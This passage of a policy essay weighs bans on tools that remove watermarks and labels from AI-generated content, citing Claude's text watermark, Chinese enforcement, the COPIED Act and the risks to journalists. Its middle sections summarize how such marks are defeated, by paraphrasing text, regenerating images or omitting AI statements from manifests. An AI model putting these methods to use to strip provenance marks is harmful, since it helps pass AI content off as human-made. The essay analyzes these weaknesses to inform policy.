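These gaps became a practical matter on August 2, 2026, when Anthropic began watermarking text produced by its AI model Claude worldwide to comply with Article 50. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, explains that such a watermark uses a secret key to divide the words the model might choose next into two groups, then nudges the model towards one of them. A single word reveals nothing, but a detector with the key can find the pattern over 500 or 1,000 words. The watermark survives copying and pasting, which file metadata generally does not.

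Removal tools appeared within days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*, reported on August 19 that developers had given one of them more than 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of interest. US searches for such tools had risen by 60% in a week. None of this shows that the tools worked. The most popular one came with no guarantee, and SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026) noted that nobody could verify the suppliers' claims because Anthropic had not released its detection method.

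Its developer supported labeling AI content but objected to this method. Claude's watermark also goes onto text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated. The AI Act does not require a mark for standard editing, and the European Commission gives grammar correction as an example. Anthropic says openly that a detected mark means only that Claude may have processed the text. Edwards defends this approach because the Act does not forbid extra marks and a watermark limited to wholly AI-written text would be little use. But readers may not know that a person could have written the marked text, and a novelist who used Claude to check spelling has an understandable reason to want the mark removed.

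The tools fell outside nearly all the rules on AI marks. California's marking duty covers images, video and audio but not text, and India's rules also leave out text. The COPIED Act is not law and has no clause on removal tools. Only Article 10 of China's Measures contains a ban that would apply to tools like these, but it protects the labels that the Measures provide for, and a watermark added under EU law is not one of them.

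### Whether to ban the tools

The case for banning removal tools is that suppliers are easier to police than users. A regulator cannot watch millions of people edit files at home, but a supplier has to advertise and usually needs a website, an app store or a payment service. Stopping one popular supplier could affect thousands of users. A ban can help even if some tools remain available. Edwards expects watermarks to remain useful in everyday life because most people will not bother with unfamiliar removal apps, and a ban would make those apps harder to find.

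The main objection to banning removal tools is that the same software has lawful uses. Edwards points out that every text editor can strip metadata, and she does so herself before posting documents online. Newsrooms delete records that could expose a source. Researchers need to attack watermarks to test how robust they are, and the EU's code depends on such work when it encourages providers to keep their threat assessments current. A broad ban could deter honest researchers from publishing while anonymous suppliers carried on from abroad. It would also do little about open-source code that thousands of people have already copied.

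A narrower ban could depend on the tool's purpose. US copyright law already prohibits devices that are primarily designed to defeat copy protection, have little other commercial use or are marketed for that purpose. A similar test for AI marks would exempt photo editors and cover a service that advertised undetectable fakes. But it would also cover the developer in the Claude case, who openly offered a removal tool and said he had no wish to deceive anyone. To exempt him, the law would have to require that the supplier intended or knew about the deception, and suppliers would soon advertise their tools as protecting privacy.

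## Whether a ban can be enforced, and whom it burdens

The case for a ban depends on four premises: marks last long enough in ordinary use for deliberate removal to make a difference, someone can detect and prove the removal, penalties deter people, and the ban does not burden honest people. None of these needs to hold perfectly, but if one fails badly, the ban could do more harm than good.

### How long marks last

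Watermarks survive ordinary handling well. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues put a Meta watermark into 500 AI-generated pictures, then compressed them, cropped them slightly or simulated a screenshot. Their checking program still classified every picture correctly, which it could not have done if the watermark had been lost.

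Deliberate attacks are more successful. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks. They also cite a 2024 research contest whose winning system removed several kinds of watermark while keeping the pictures' quality high. Text is harder to protect than pictures. According to Young and colleagues, paraphrasing can defeat every method of watermarking text, and detectors also do worse on short passages. Many AI pictures never had a durable mark. In an audit that Nemecek and colleagues cite, only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

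The marks on a picture can also contradict each other. The same researchers produced AI pictures with a watermark that identified them as synthetic and a valid manifest that described only human editing. They did this without breaking any cryptography, by leaving out the statement that AI had made the picture, which C2PA's standard does not require. They knew of no working verification system that compares the two marks, though their own program did so without error on 3,500 test images. They signed the manifests with a certificate they had made themselves, so a checker that uses C2PA's trust list should not have accepted these as trusted. Still, a ban on removal would do little about this kind of deception, because nobody has removed either mark.

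China built its system mainly on metadata, which is easier to lose than a watermark. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates a February 2026 article by Yu Yonghe, who heads the regulator's network technology bureau. Yu accepts that watermarks are robust but says many small and medium-sized platforms could not manage them. The rules therefore combine explicit labels with metadata and let companies decide how to protect the metadata against tampering. To save money, the rules have the metadata record only the last platform that distributed a file, and they do not require platforms to run AI detection on uploads.

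This made labeling possible on a very large scale. Within four months, Yu reports, major AI services had labeled more than 150 billion items and given users over a billion labeled files, and social platforms had added notices to more than 220 million posts. In a survey one month after the rules took effect, 60% of respondents thought the labels helped them recognize AI content. The totals are the regulator's own preliminary counts of labels applied, and they don't show how many labels were still there when someone saw the content.

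Supporters can reply that fragile things also deserve legal protection. For example, the law forbids opening other people's sealed letters, even though anyone can do it. A fragile mark can still be useful if Edwards is right that most people will not bother with removal tools.

Susser and colleagues defend watermarks on different grounds. They argue that watermarks are poor evidence about a single item but could help measure how much AI content is circulating on, say, a music streaming service, much as wastewater tests show how far a disease has spread in a town. A few determined people removing watermarks would barely affect the measurement. But this is a better argument for watermarking than for a ban, since the measurement does not depend on punishing those people.

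### Detecting and proving removal

In June 2026 the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily tested whether platforms detect AI pictures after someone has used a removal tool on them (尹, 2026, *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险*). A reporter searched a second-hand marketplace and found dozens of these tools, most priced between 1 and 10 yuan (less than $1.50). The reporter bought two and subscribed to an app that was presented as a teleprompter but offered the same service.

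The reporter then posed as a maker of handmade jewelry and posted AI-generated pictures on several social platforms without declaring that they were AI-generated. Every platform labeled the original pictures within ten minutes. None labeled the processed copies, and a picture that originally had a visible AI notice also went unlabeled. Within days the invented brand had a few followers, and someone asked how to buy the earrings.

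The test was small, and the newspaper did not name the platforms. But the reporter uploaded the same pictures before and after processing, so the tools are the most likely explanation. One technical director told the newspaper that the tools were crude and that a real hidden watermark would survive them. Other experts blamed the platforms' quick initial checks. Examining every upload closely would take a lot of computing power and slow the service. Better detection is therefore possible, but China has chosen not to require platforms to pay for it.

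Even if a platform recognizes a picture as AI-generated, a regulator enforcing Article 10 would still have to show that the picture once had a label, that a particular person removed it, and that they did so maliciously. A missing label proves little, because ordinary uploads lose metadata too. A surviving watermark could show which company's system made the picture, and therefore that it probably had a label at first, but not who deleted the label or why. Since the metadata names only the last platform, investigators may not be able to tell where the label disappeared.

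A case at the Beijing Internet Court shows how hard it can be to prove even a simpler violation. *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释* (费, 2026) reports that a platform hid a text posted by a user named Tang and suspended Tang's right to post after its algorithm classified the text as AI-generated and unlabeled. When Tang sued, the platform argued that its algorithm was a trade secret and that it did not have to explain the finding.

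The court accepted that platforms may check for AI content, but it ordered this one to restore the text and delete the violation from its records. Tang had written the piece on the spot, so demanding drafts as proof of authorship was unrealistic. Because the platform controlled the algorithm and its results, it had to give a reasonable explanation. This was a contract dispute about a missing label, and the court did not rule that the algorithm was wrong about Tang. But if an unexplained detection result can't justify hiding a post, it should not be sufficient evidence that someone maliciously deleted a label.

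Cases against people who sell removal tools are easier to prove, because their advertisements are evidence. Chen Qiugu, a lawyer whom 尹 quotes, argues that marketing a tool as a way to beat AI detection shows malicious intent and clearly sets the tool apart from ordinary photo-editing software. Chen adds that a seller who knows customers use the tool for fraud could, in serious cases, be guilty of assisting online crime. However, some sellers already describe their products as general photo editors to avoid liability.

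### Whether penalties deter

A person who cares only about money will leave a label alone if the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is greater than the gain from removing the label. If the gain is 50 yuan and the fine is 1,000, the authorities would have to fine more than one remover in 20. China's Measures set no fine, so these amounts are only an illustration, but they show why the chance of punishment matters so much when a removal tool costs less than a cup of coffee.

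China publishes many enforcement figures, but they are of little use for estimating the chance of being caught removing a label, because they mostly count other violations. In February 2026 regulators announced action against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls this the first major enforcement action disclosed since the labeling rules began and describes the offense as failing to label. TechNode, a technology news site, reports that the violations included invented stories and impersonation of public figures. The totals could include someone who posted an unlabeled picture of a fake disaster, whether its label had been removed or it never had one.

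In April the regulator penalized three ByteDance services, including the video editor CapCut and the image service Dreamina, for failing to label AI content properly, as TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) reports. China Daily's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists inquiries, orders to correct the problem, warnings, and unspecified penalties for the individuals responsible, but mentions no fine.

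A national campaign against AI misuse began the same month. According to 尹, its priority targets included tutorials on removing labels and the supply of removal tools. The July results in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) cover more than 26,000 accounts and over 1,300 unlawful AI goods withdrawn from sale. Some of those goods may have been removal tools, but the regulator did not break the figure down.

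Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that the authorities had acted against more than 49,000 accounts by September. The full Chinese notice, 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), seems to count only the campaign's second phase. It gives seven kinds of example, including distorted versions of literary classics, fake rescue scenes and disturbing videos aimed at children, but none involves removing a label.

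Figures on labels alone also point to missing or incorrect labels. MLex's *China removes 241,000 mislabeled short videos in content-labeling crackdown* (2026) reports that between May and July platforms also added or corrected labels on more than 1.27 million short videos, about five times as many as they removed. Correcting a label is a sensible response to carelessness, but it doesn't punish anyone.

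There appears to be no public record of a penalty imposed specifically for removing a label or selling a removal tool. The closest is 尹's remark that the authorities had already dealt with some people who shared tutorials or sold tools, but 尹 gave no names, numbers or penalties. Yu had promised firm action against such tools in February. TMTPost (2026) reports that the social platform RedNote also warned that month of severe penalties for anyone who posted tutorials on removing labels, but that is a private company's rule.

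Regulators may have punished people who remove watermarks without announcing it. But unannounced penalties do little to deter others. The newspaper's reporter still found dozens of removal tools with a simple search almost ten months after the ban took effect.

A labeling rule is unlikely to deter people who deceive the public with AI, because they already risk much heavier penalties under other laws. *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言10起典型案例* (张, 2026) describes ten cases of AI-generated rumors and impersonation that the police published in November 2026. One person had faked a video of a glass bridge collapsing and another a flooded night market. The police took criminal measures against three suspects and imposed administrative penalties in the other seven cases. None of the descriptions mentions removing a label. The laws cited allow up to ten days' detention for deliberately spreading rumors that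 disturb public order, and up to seven years in prison for inventing a disaster if the false report has serious consequences.

Supporters have a better case that a ban can be enforced against companies. A large platform has a known address, a business to protect and employees whom regulators can question. China's biggest services started labeling quickly, which suggests that such companies respond to pressure, although they were complying with a duty to label, not a ban on removal. The COPIED Act's rule for large platforms might work similarly, but the bill has not become law, so there is no enforcement record to judge it by.

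### Whether honest people are spared

Some people have good reasons to remove a mark. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* uses hypothetical scenarios to examine how provenance systems could expose people. In one, quoted in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), a documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her foreign distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports, and she has never opened the advanced menu where she could turn this off.

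While finishing a film, she records a confrontation between managers and workers who are organizing without official recognition. She sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organization abroad, but her name is attached to it.

C2PA's designers had anticipated part of this problem. Version 1.0 of the standard let people sign anonymously and redact sensitive information (WITNESS, 2022). But those options help only people who know the information is there. The filmmaker's immediate problem is a bad default setting. A ban on removal would add to it if the ban made her or the organization hesitate to delete her name after finding it in the file.

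China's Article 10 would probably not apply to ordinary camera footage, but it could apply if she had used an AI tool to replace the workers' faces and the tool had added an implicit label. Deleting that label to protect her identity would not be malicious in the ordinary sense. But malice is undefined, so an official who disliked the footage might call the deletion malicious. Yu presents the labeling system partly as a way to establish who generated a piece of content, so some regulators may regard anonymity as a problem in itself.

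The COPIED Act would protect her much better, because neither she nor the organization receiving the clip would be removing her name to deceive customers. She would be worse off if she noticed her name only after uploading the clip to a large video site, because the bill's stricter rule for platforms could stop the site from deleting her name.

WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI, as Techdirt notes, but it worries that governments will use provenance systems to identify people. Under C2PA's current standard, a state could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can have valid credentials. A ban on removing credentials would then also prevent those journalists from removing their names. These scenarios are hypothetical, but legislators still need to check what information a mark contains before they ban its removal.

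Independent security researchers also need to remove and forge marks. Nemecek and colleagues made pictures with misleading manifests to show that current checks miss them, and they published their code so others could repeat the work. Young and colleagues want the industry to keep attacking its own marking methods and be open about the weaknesses it finds.

The COPIED Act would not restrict academics who test watermarks, while in China the legality of their work would depend on how officials judged their motives. Researchers at a large platform might still be at legal risk under the Act, because its exception for security research does not cover tests of another company's marks.

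Supporters can answer most of these objections by limiting the ban to commercial deceivers and large platforms. The filmmaker and the academic would then have little to fear. But this limit would leave out much of the conduct that worries the public. In eight of the ten cases that the Chinese police published, the stated motive was to attract attention and followers. In another, a fan was venting anger about a performer. Only one person was plainly deceiving customers, by using a public figure's likeness to sell goods in a livestream. An American court might decide that building an audience for profit also affects commerce, but prosecutors would have to argue that.

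A rule for large platforms is easier to enforce because their own records show what their software does to metadata. It can still burden honest people who want their names removed from files they upload. The COPIED Act could largely avoid this by exempting personal information from its rule against stripping metadata, as California's ban does.
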